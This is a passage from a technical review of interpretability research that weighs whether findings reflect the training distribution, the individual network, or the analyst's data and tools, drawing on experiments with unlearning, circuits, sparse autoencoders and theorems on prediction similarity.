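With k = 1, this factor is 1 when the two numbers are equal and about 0.03 when they differ by 29. A Pizza network gets the hard pairs right by using several circles that are weak on different pairs. Its confidence still depends on how far apart the numbers are, and one of Zhong and colleagues' two tests for telling the algorithms apart uses only the outputs. A defender of the distribution view can therefore argue that the mechanisms differed because the predictions differed.

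### Matched predictions, different abilities

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, came much closer to holding the predictions fixed. They were studying unlearning, the attempt to remove an ability from a trained model. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model with the same architecture, which they called the oracle, on only the English.

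They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text. They trained a third model the same way, starting from random weights. The measured difference between each model's predictions and the oracle's fell towards zero, so on the tested text all three models behaved as if they had never learned Korean.

The differences appeared when Lee and colleagues trained each model on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned the language quickly. The oracle and the model that had started from random weights were much slower, and their learning curves closely matched. A parallel experiment on arithmetic, in which multiplication and division were the abilities to remove, showed the same pattern, which held at every learning rate tested.

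This is the best evidence in the section for the network view, because the three models' outputs were almost indistinguishable, yet one model kept something the others lacked. This is consistent with the theorems. Fine-tuning adjusts every layer, and the earlier layers of two models may differ greatly before fine-tuning even if their final embeddings are linear images of each other.

Another method in the same paper supports the idea that the old weights carried the ability. Lee and colleagues took a model that no longer displayed the unwanted ability, partly overwrote its weights with random noise, and then trained it to recover its previous outputs. More noise made the model more resistant to relearning the ability, but the repair then took more training. At the highest noise setting, the model was as resistant as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data.

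The evidence is limited because Lee and colleagues matched the models on samples of English and Korean, or of arithmetic, and the models may have differed in other contexts. The match was also close but not exact, and Nielsen and colleagues' theorem on nearly equal predictions allows large differences even in the last layer. Relearning speed is itself a measure of behaviour. The experiment didn't locate the remaining Korean in the activations, so it shows that the internals differed but not what a probe would have found.

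Part of the result also fits the distribution view. Only one of the three models had ever learned to predict real Korean, and it was the one that relearned it quickly. Its weights still reflected its original training text after its predictions had stopped doing so, so the predictions alone would not have revealed the difference. Explaining the result this way preserves a link between a network and its data, but it means giving up the step the theorems depend on, which is using the predictive distribution in place of the training distribution.

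Biderman and colleagues describe another case in which a network's internals preserved a trace of its history. Some neurons respond only to particular classes of output, so they looked promising for interpretation. Later studies found that these neurons harm performance and are left over from an early stage of training. A catalogue of them would have described how the network developed more than what it needed to predict well.

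### The same steps, carried out by different heads

For language models, the most detailed comparisons are of circuits. A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on one task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in the Pythia models, which come with 154 saved checkpoints from a training run of 300 billion tokens. They studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations outside it with activations from an altered input. They kept the smallest circuit they found that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

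They looked most closely at sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Pythia's circuit for this task consists mainly of attention heads, the parallel units of attention within a layer. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice and pass their output to a second group, which steers later heads away from that name. Finally, "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence, while "copy-suppression" heads lower the score of the repeated one.

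The heads that do these jobs change during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which finds the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost that function towards the end of training, as a head in another layer gained it. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable during these changes. A finding about a particular head can therefore stop being true as training continues, without any visible change in what the network does.

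The steps themselves persisted through training. For each step, Tigges and colleagues removed the heads they had assigned to it and compared the effect with that of removing every component that could have contributed. The assigned heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the full effect, and the name-mover and copy-suppression heads for more than 70%. These scores did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles, and they were also high in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Name-mover heads appeared at a similar point in training across model sizes, after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

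The agreement across model sizes is more useful than the agreement across checkpoints from one run, because models of different sizes cannot inherit each other's weights. The Pythia models do share their training data, however.

Models trained from different random seeds offer a more direct comparison, because their size and training data are the same. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models resolve ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For 504 pairs of sentences, they measured the distance between a model's two representations of the ambiguous word and tested how well these distances predicted human ratings of how related the two meanings were. Distances from the 14-million-parameter model explained 15% of the variance in the ratings, and distances from the 410-million-parameter model explained 52%.

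They then searched for heads that attend from the ambiguous word back to the word that clarifies its meaning. In the smaller model, the strongest was head 2 of layer 3, which on average placed 0.76 of its attention on the clarifying word, about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for the model's heads. During training, this head and head 1 of the same layer began attending more to the clarifying word at roughly the same time as the model's performance improved. Disabling the heads they identified made performance worse, particularly in the smaller model.

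Rivière and Trott repeated the developmental analysis of the smaller model on nine training runs with different random seeds. According to Biderman and colleagues, the layers that contained the most responsible heads varied from seed to seed. The claim "Layer 3 does the disambiguation" therefore applies to one run of Pythia-14M, and a model from another run on the same data may disambiguate in a different layer.

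Even the label "disambiguation head" may overstate what such a head does. When Rivière and Trott put "kind of" between the clarifying word and the ambiguous one, or used a verb instead of an adjective as the clue, the heads in the smaller model were quite sensitive to the change. Several heads in the larger model were much less sensitive. Two networks can therefore both contain "disambiguation heads" that follow rather different rules.

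### How much the recurring algorithm concedes

The natural reply is that the mechanism recurs and only the parts vary. Biderman and colleagues argue that a claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level of description, because it describes a detail of one implementation, and a scientific theory needs descriptions that remain true when such details change.

This reply leaves much of the network view intact. Biderman and colleagues themselves observe that most circuit analysis studies a single model, and often a single checkpoint. Where the results name layers, heads or neurons, they describe only that network. A description of the algorithm tells a researcher what to look for in the next model, but to disable or steer the mechanism there, the researcher has to find its parts again.

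The higher-level description also has to be specific enough that it could be false. Any two networks with the same behaviour share an algorithm if it is described coarsely enough. Networks P and Q, for instance, both combine the three choices two at a time. The account that Tigges and colleagues tested could more easily be false, because it specifies which kinds of head feed into which others. One part of it did fail to carry over to the 160-million-parameter model, whose circuit had no heads dedicated to spotting duplicate tokens, while the larger models' circuits did.

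Where an algorithm does recur across the Pythia models, the reason may be their shared architecture or training set-up rather than their shared data. In the modular addition experiments, changing the amount of attention changed the algorithm even though the data stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions than the simple tasks they chose. On this evidence, the network view looks right about individual components, but the case that whole algorithms are specific to individual language models is still weak.

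Some evidence does support the case for the network. Biderman and colleagues cite several studies, one of them based on hundreds of small models, in which even the high-level mechanism varied widely between networks, and the networks behaved differently in edge cases. These networks are not strictly distribution-equivalent, because their predictions differ in those cases. Defenders of the distribution view can therefore argue that networks with the same predictions would have had the same mechanisms. But the training text constrains predictions least in edge cases, so this defence makes it harder to claim that the text determined the mechanism.

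## The case for the analyst's data and method

The distribution view and the network view share the assumption that a finding describes something the network learned. On the analyst view, the pattern may instead come from the researcher's inputs or from the tool.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

The most general version of this argument comes from *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It distinguishes features of the activations, which are patterns that help describe a layer's activations compactly, from features of the model, which are the quantities the network's computations use. Sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis usually analyse one layer in isolation, so they search for features of the activations. The post argues that these will often differ from the features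 of the model.

One of its examples is a network that computes a function of two numbers, x and y. Every point (x, y) in the data lies on a complicated curve, but the network doesn't use this fact. For a simple version, suppose that y always equals x² in the data, that the hidden layer stores x and y, and that the network outputs x + y. A plot of the hidden activations will show a parabola, and a sparse autoencoder will probably assign a separate latent (an entry in its dictionary) to each stretch of it. But no step of the computation depends on the parabola, and the network still outputs 3 for the point (2, 1), which is not on it.

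The parabola would appear in any network that passes x and y along. This is a problem for the distribution view, because the finding could be true of the training distribution and recur in many networks without any of them having learned it. Apollo Research expects such cases to be common, since text reflects far more regularities than a finite network could use, and many of them will remain in the activations.

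Intervening on the activations can expose a case like this one. As one reader commented under the post, a researcher can change the supposed feature and check whether the output changes as expected. Someone replied that this gives some signal about whether a feature is causal, but that the test is too unambitious. Nobody knows exactly what the network should do after the change, and changing a direction that is merely close to one of the model's features would also have an effect.

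An intervention helps less with the post's example of coloured shapes, in which a network represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Suppose the first coordinate of its activations is 1 for red and −1 for blue, the second is 1 for square and −1 for circle, and later layers read the two coordinates separately. Two dictionaries, each with four entries of length 1, can describe these activations perfectly.

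| Object | Activation | Dictionary of properties | Dictionary of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | "red" and "square", strength 1 each | "red square", strength 1.4 |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | "red" and "circle", strength 1 each | "red circle", strength 1.4 |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | "blue" and "square", strength 1 each | "blue square", strength 1.4 |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | "blue" and "circle", strength 1 each | "blue circle", strength 1.4 |

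Training pushes a sparse autoencoder to use few active entries, or entries with a low total strength. Both pressures favor a dictionary of objects, such as "red square", over a dictionary of properties, such as "red" and "square", although the properties match what the network does. Steering with "red square" would still change the output, so that entry would pass a causal test even though no later layer detects red squares.

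Some readers thought this would do little harm. Red squares and red circles are the only red things in the example, so a researcher can recover the effect of "red" by looking at both. Apollo Research's team replied that one could defend individual neurons in the same way, since they describe the activations perfectly and every feature of the model is some combination of them. The difficulty is knowing which pieces to combine, and if a researcher has to consult later layers to find out, then one layer's activations were not enough.

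The team accepted that sparse autoencoders don't always learn combinations. If three colours and three shapes could be active at once, a dictionary of pairs would need nine active entries and a dictionary of properties only six, so a well-tuned autoencoder would learn the properties. The sparser dictionary might still not be the one the network uses. The team also agreed that its examples are not conclusive, which is why the title includes the words "may be doomed".

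### Interpretable features in random networks

These examples are hypothetical, but researchers can measure how much a tool and its inputs contribute in practice by applying the tool to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained them on copies of the models in which random numbers with matching means and variances replaced the trained weights. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent input vector.

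The researchers then sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a language model write an explanation of when each latent was active. The language model then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in new examples activated the latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores on this task for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. Random weights scored lower than trained weights in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

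The explanation may be that text already has the structure that a sparse autoencoder is designed to find. Most words are rare, so a list of the words in a passage is a sparse description of it. In one of Heap and colleagues' toy models, the input is roughly x = Dz, where z is a long list of quantities, most of them small, and D is a matrix. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same z along new directions. Other simulations in the paper suggest that random layers may also make their inputs sparser, and the paper leaves open which effect matters more.

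A network with random weights predicts text very poorly, so the equivalence theorems behind the distribution view cannot explain why it shares a pattern with a trained network. The pattern most likely comes from the sentences or the architecture that the two have in common. A finding that recurs in ten trained networks is therefore weak evidence about learning until someone has looked for it in an untrained one.

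The random networks did differ from the trained ones in how many different tokens activated each latent. In the later layers of trained models, latents activated on a wider range of tokens, whereas with random weights they mostly activated on one or a few. So the baseline discredited one score and suggested a more informative one. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess by Karvonen and others, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare, so sparsity in the input is a poorer guide to meaning. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that autoencoders capture nothing beyond what a random network contains.

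### One network, many dictionaries

An interpretability tool can produce different results even when the network and the text stay the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order and varying only the autoencoders' random starting weights. They then used an algorithm to pair each of the roughly 32,000 latents in one autoencoder with a latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if the vector for detecting it and the vector for writing it back into the activations both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

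Only 42% of the latents were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Two runs of a larger dictionary, with 131,000 latents and trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their latents. Some unshared latents had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent matched to it was active on fragments of words, often in languages other than English.

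Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less between runs. They should overlap more if each run finds a different sample of features because the network has more than one dictionary can hold, since a larger dictionary would miss fewer of them. The share of latents unique to one run also fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that does not, though nine runs are not many to extrapolate from.

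Autoencoders may also give different results from run to run because some features are curved. An autoencoder has to approximate a curve with many short segments, and different runs may divide it differently. In a similar example from Apollo Research, an autoencoder might describe a curve in a ten-dimensional space with 500 latents, while the network uses 100 directions that follow some stretches closely and others only roughly. The input to the first layer of GPT-2 small contains a real curve of this sort, which encodes each token's position. Bushnaq goes further in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, arguing that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations at all. If so, better autoencoder training would not solve the problem.

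The amount of instability depends on design choices. Longer training and an older design that penalises the total strength of the active latents both increased the overlap between runs. Earlier work with that design and smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% overlap in GPT-2. Using the same seed can also produce agreement. Another group had used a public collection of autoencoders to match features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, which probably helped the features to match.

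Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. That seems right for the list as a whole. There is a stronger case that the model uses a latent that recurs in all nine runs, but every run used the same network and the same text, so their agreement cannot rule out a pattern like the parabola.

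### One neuron, several meanings

The sentences an analyst chooses can affect a finding as much as the choice of tool. An early demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), examined the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. The sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with the date of an event, and those from novels described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

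Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four datasets, without knowing whether a set contained top-activating sentences or a random selection. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. But they also saw one in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, which have no special role in the network. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets.

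Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the geometry of BERT's representations. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences form clusters within it, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same cluster and resemble one another. Some directions do track a concept, either within one dataset or across more than one. For about 27% of the word and neuron pairs tested in the novels, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activation increased. About 7% showed such a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

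The recommended remedy is to repeat the analysis on several datasets, which requires no new model. Poulis and colleagues used the same kind of test when they gave negated statements to the early-layer truth probes and revealed the probes' problem with negation. Getting the same result on several datasets is good evidence against this particular illusion, but the datasets have to differ in a relevant way. For example, four collections of affirmative statements about geography would not have revealed the problem with negation.

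### When the intervention creates the effect

Interventions can also mislead, even though they act on the network's computation. This is a particular risk when a researcher uses an optimiser to find a direction that produces the desired effect.

Activation patching runs a network on one input while replacing some activations with those from another input. A researcher can also patch along a single direction v, which changes only the component of the activation along v. If A is the source and B the recipient, the new activation is

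act_B + (p_A − p_B)v,

where p_A and p_B are the components of the two activations along v, a vector of length 1.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, use a toy network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the middle unit plus the last. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works by using the difference in the first unit, which has no connection to the output, to activate the middle unit, which is always 0 in normal operation. Its success could be mistaken for evidence that the network stores x along this direction.

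They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the kind of John-and-Mary sentences that Tigges and colleagues also used. They searched for a direction carrying the order of the two names. One search covered the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP, a block that processes each token's activations separately. Another covered the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, at the same depth. A score of 0% means a patch left the model's preference for the correct name unchanged, and a score above 100% means it reversed the preference on average.

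| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction from the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that cannot influence the output on its own. Replacing the MLP's entire activation slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name, so the MLP evidently does not normally pass on the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. The residual stream direction passed all of these checks.

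Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers. They apply the test to the toy network's last unit, which everyone agrees carries x. An increase in the last unit cancels out if the middle unit falls by half as much, so even the direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer. Wu and colleagues also note that patching the MLP direction switched the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure.

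The objection weakens one of the checks, the comparison with and without the disconnected part, but it does not explain the −8% from replacing the whole MLP activation. The two sides disagree less here than their language suggests, since neither thinks the MLP direction shows how GPT-2 normally does the task. It matters for the analyst view that a successful steering experiment can depend on a state the network never enters by itself. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in places such as the residual stream, which all of a layer's information must pass through, and checking the direction's role by means other than its final effect.

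### Baselines and information from the rest of the network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using baselines more systematically. Its title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper produces a similar result with a BERT model with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe could predict from the model's activations whether a review was positive, with better than trivial accuracy.

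The proposed test repeats the whole analysis on several randomised copies of the network and compares the trained network's result with theirs. Twenty copies are enough to give a p-value just under 0.05, since the smallest possible p-value with B copies is 1/(B + 1). For probes, the test removed some false discoveries and made many apparent effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise a single block, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained checkpoint, and each version tests a different alternative explanation.

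Beating a random network shows that training made a difference, but not whether the model's feature is "red" or "red square". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such cases as problems of identifiability. It uses the term for whether measurements of one network determine an explanation of it, whereas the theorems on equal predictions concern whether a predictive distribution determines a network's vectors. The paper proposes that researchers specify the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will accept, and how they will measure errors. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest average error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore.

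For probes and autoencoders, many explanations often fit because the tool is too flexible, and the paper's main remedy is to narrow the set of acceptable explanations. Researchers should report that narrowing as an assumption. For circuits, many explanations often fit because several pathways could each produce the behaviour alone, so the paper recommends more varied and targeted interventions. If several explanations still fit equally well, it recommends reporting all of them.

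Apollo Research prefers to give interpretability tools more information about the network. Its example is a layer of ten hidden units that together approximate x². The output uses one weighted combination of the units, but the activations don't distinguish that combination from the others. One reader observed that gradients identify it. A gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in each unit, and in this network it always points along the combination the output uses.

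Other tools draw on several layers. Transcoders learn sparse features that predict a layer's output from its input, and crosscoders learn features for several layers together. Another reader pointed out that if a layer only rotated a curve like the parabola, both tools would still divide the curve into segments before and after the rotation. Apollo Research's team agreed, and considers these tools a step in the right direction, but doubts that the standard version of any public method can handle all of the team's examples. When it wrote the post, the team was trying to break the weights into circuits without first dividing the activations into features.

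The weights contain the whole computation, so a method based on them would avoid mistaking a pattern in the analyst's sentences for a mechanism, but it would still need data. As one commenter noted, someone who fully understands how a classifier separates A from B cannot judge its safety without knowing what A and B are, and the same weights could be safe for one set of inputs and unsafe for another.

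## Whether nearly equal predictions are enough

The theorems behind the distribution view require exactly equal predictions, which separately trained language models never make, so better tools alone would not establish the view. It also needs a proof that when two models make almost equal predictions, one model's embeddings are almost a linear transformation of the other's. Whether this is true depends on how one measures "almost equal", and Nielsen and colleagues showed that it is false for the most common measure.

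### What KL divergence overlooks

That measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single context x it is

KL(x) = Σ p(y | x) · log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)],

where the sum runs over all tokens y, and p and p′ are the two models' probabilities. Averaging over contexts drawn from the data gives one number for the pair, which is zero only if the models agree in those contexts. Ordinary training also minimises a KL divergence. A model's expected loss on text equals its divergence from the process that produced the text, plus a constant that the model cannot affect.

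The formula weights each token by its probability under the first model. If that model gives a token one chance in a million and the second gives it one in a billion, the token adds only about 0.000007 to the total, although the two probabilities differ by a factor of a thousand.

Nielsen and colleagues use this in their Theorem 3.1. A small version of their construction has two coordinates and four tokens. In the first model, the unembeddings of A, B, C and D point east, north, west and south, and all have length ρ. Every context has one likely next token, and the context's embedding has length 1 and points roughly towards that token's unembedding. The embeddings therefore form four clusters. In the second model, the unembeddings of C and D swap places, and their clusters move with them. Each context still has the same most likely token, and the angle between the context's embedding and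 that token's unembedding is unchanged.

No linear map connects the two sets of embeddings. A linear map always sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors. The centres of clusters A and C are opposite in the first model, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but perpendicular in the second, at (1, 0) and (0, −1).

For the context at the centre of cluster A, both models assign A a probability of about 91% when ρ = 3. The first model assigns 4.5% to D and 0.2% to C, the second does the reverse, and the KL divergence for this context is 0.13. Raising ρ to 9 leaves the embeddings unchanged, but both models now assign A more than 99.97%, and the divergence falls to 0.001. Yet the models disagree much more about C and D than before: the first makes D about 8,100 times as likely as C, and the second does the reverse.

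The theorem guarantees such pairs for any KL divergence above zero if the models have at least two coordinates and more tokens than coordinates. Nielsen and colleagues illustrated this by spacing unembeddings evenly around a circle, permuting them together with their clusters, and then lengthening them.

| Length of the unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation of the embeddings |
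|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The correlation, which would be 1 if the embeddings were linearly equivalent, stays near zero while the KL divergence falls by almost four orders of magnitude. Nielsen and colleagues built these models by hand, so the table shows that such models can exist but not whether training tends to produce them.

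### Why improbable tokens matter to a probe

The construction may be relevant to language because, as Nielsen and colleagues point out, often only a few next tokens are plausible. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on a few tokens, and how it ranks the tens of thousands of others has little effect on the KL divergence.

Real text constrains a model more than the four-token example does. After "She opened the", many tokens are plausible, and the divergence between two models is small only if they give those tokens similar probability ratios. Since a token has the same unembedding in every context, similar ratios in one context also limit how far the models can differ in others. However, for a model with 4,096 coordinates, the proof for exactly equal predictions used the log-ratios among 4,097 tokens in every context, and few contexts have that many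 plausible continuations. The partial constraints from millions of contexts might still add up to a nearly linear relation. Theorem 3.1 neither rules that out for language models nor supports it.

The improbable tokens matter because they can affect a probe's score. Under the diversity condition, any probe vector is a weighted sum of unembedding differences, so a probe's score on the final embedding is a weighted sum of log-ratios of next-token probabilities, plus a constant. A probe for English might depend on how much less likely "perché" is than "because", even in a context where neither is a likely next token. Two models could differ on that ratio with almost no effect on the KL divergence between them, and the same probe could then work in one and fail in the other.

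### Distances that count every token

Nielsen and colleagues then looked for a measure of closeness that does control the embeddings. Their log-likelihood variance distance starts from a token's log-probability in every context. It divides these numbers by ψ(y), the standard deviation across contexts of the log-ratio between y and a reference token. After doing the same for the second model, it measures how much the difference between the two varies from context to context:

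√Var_x [ log p(y | x) / ψ(y) − log p′(y | x) / ψ′(y) ].

The distance is essentially the largest such value over all tokens but one, or over a matching set of values that compares contexts instead of tokens. Two more terms with a very small weight make it a distance in the mathematical sense. Because it is based on the largest value, a single mismatched token can put two models far apart, however improbable that token is. For the hand-built models in the table, the distance is about 1.32 in every row.

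According to Theorem 4.6, if this distance is at most ε and some technical conditions hold, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates. The dissimilarity runs from 0 to 1 and compares the log-ratios that the embeddings produce, so replacing a model with a distribution-equivalent one leaves it unchanged. The bound has a factor of 2 because each log-ratio involves two tokens, and a factor of M because errors add up over the coordinates.

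The dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so the theorem's bound is uninformative once ε reaches 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for two coordinates but only about 0.00012 for 4,096, and even the worst-matched token has to fall below it. Two separately trained language models are very unlikely to come that close. But the bound is loose, so missing the threshold is not evidence that their embeddings differ. When Nielsen and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of a two-dimensional model until the distance reached 0.25, the dissimilarity was still no more than 0.1.

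*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, uses a simpler measure called logit distance. The logits are the dot products f(x)·g(y), shifted so that they average zero in each context. The logit distance is the square root of the average squared difference between two models' logits. In the four-token example with ρ = 9, the squared difference at the centre of cluster A is 162, although the KL divergence there is only 0.001.

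A small logit distance between two models guarantees a high canonical correlation, although the guarantee weakens if the logits barely vary in some direction. If a linear probe reproduces a concept exactly from one model's embeddings, some linear probe on the other model's embeddings reproduces it with an error of at most a constant times the squared logit distance. The constant depends on the weights needed to build the probe vector from unembeddings, so this guarantee is weakest when those weights are large. The probe theorem is the most useful of the group for the distribution view because it concerns the kind of finding that interpretability researchers report and doesn't require exactly equal predictions.

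It would be convenient if a small KL divergence implied a small logit distance. It does if no probability in either model falls below some floor τ, in which case

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL.

But with 50,000 tokens, the floor can be at most 1 in 50,000, which would make every token equally likely. Even at that floor, the bound multiplies the KL divergence by about 23 million, so a divergence of 0.0001 would allow a squared logit distance of more than 2,000. Real models give many tokens far lower probabilities, which makes the factor even larger. A better proof could not improve the bound much, since the paper also shows that the dependence on τ is close to the best possible.

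### Classifiers that agree about the labels

Two experiments on images used networks that researchers trained rather than built. In the first, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten classifiers, each from a different random start, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave the embeddings only two coordinates, so the clusters can be plotted. Cars and trucks were neighbours in all ten networks, as were cats and dogs. Other arrangements varied. Aeroplanes and birds were neighbours in five networks, but frogs lay between them in four others.

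One pair of networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. Trucks lay between cars and ships in the first network and between cars and horses in the second.

The two networks' predictions were not close, although the result resembles what Theorem 3.1 describes. The KL divergence between them was about 1.13, which means that for labels drawn from the first network's predictions, the first network assigned about three times the probability that the second did (as a geometric mean). Because each photograph has a single correct label, the test loss is also a KL divergence, from the correct labels to the network's predictions. The networks were therefore about as far from each other as from the correct labels. Their log-likelihood variance distance was 1.55, far above the 0.25 at which the bound becomes informative. The experiment shows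 that networks with similar losses can have dissimilar embeddings, but it does not show this for networks with nearly equal predictions.

The two-dimensional space may also exaggerate the effect. A cluster on a circle has only two neighbours, so if trucks sit between cars and ships, no other class can be next to trucks. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a cluster could be close to many others at once, and retrained networks might be less likely to arrange the clusters differently.

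In the second experiment, from their follow-up, Nielsen and colleagues tested directly whether a linear concept survives distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher's predictions. They trained the teacher to sort synthetic pictures of birds into 33 classes and to make 33 attributes, such as crest colour, linearly readable from its ten-dimensional embeddings. One group of students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher's class probabilities. Two other groups minimised versions of the logit distance, one using absolute differences and the other squared differences.

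| | Class accuracy | Accuracy of linear probes for the attributes | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Students trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Students trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Students trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would give an attribute accuracy of about 0.03, so the KL-trained students classified birds slightly better than their teacher but lost nearly all of the linearly readable attributes. The logit-trained students kept most of these attributes, although they too were trained only to match the teacher's scores for the 33 classes. Much of the attribute information must have been recoverable from those scores, including the scores of classes to which the teacher assigned very low probabilities.

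The students trained on logits also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it, which weakens the comparison. The KL-trained students may have lost the attributes partly because they imitated the teacher less well by every measure. A cleaner test would compare students with the same KL divergence but different logit distances. Even so, a researcher who checked only the class accuracy would not have known that probes for the attributes had stopped working.

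It is unclear whether the probabilities a language model gives to unlikely tokens contain anything so useful. Nielsen and colleagues warn that a model's scores for unlikely labels may be noise, which a student model trained to match them would learn. They leave experiments on language models to future work.

### Whether larger models converge

The gap between nearly equal and exactly equal predictions might matter less in practice if larger and better-trained models had increasingly similar embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues found some evidence of this in small networks. They generated points in a plane and labelled each by its angle, so that a class consisted of one slice of a circle and the opposite slice. They trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with an accuracy above 90%. Whether there were 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, wider networks had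 more similar representations and a smaller average log-likelihood variance distance from each other. Both measures also varied less between pairs of wider networks.

This agrees with the image experiments by Roeder and colleagues. It also supports the idea behind the theorem, since predictions and representations converged together. But the embeddings in the newer experiment had two coordinates at every width. Widening a language model normally adds coordinates to its embeddings, which makes the condition ε < 1/(2M) harder to satisfy. The predictions of wider language models would have to converge fast enough to still meet that condition.

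Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision models and language models grow, they measure the distance between data points in increasingly similar ways, and that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, interpretability findings would describe something even more general than a training distribution, since the models learn from different data.

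In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the apparent trend came from the measurements. One common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities among a set of inputs in two networks. It is above zero even for unrelated representations, and it rises as the number of coordinates grows relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best match is higher by chance.

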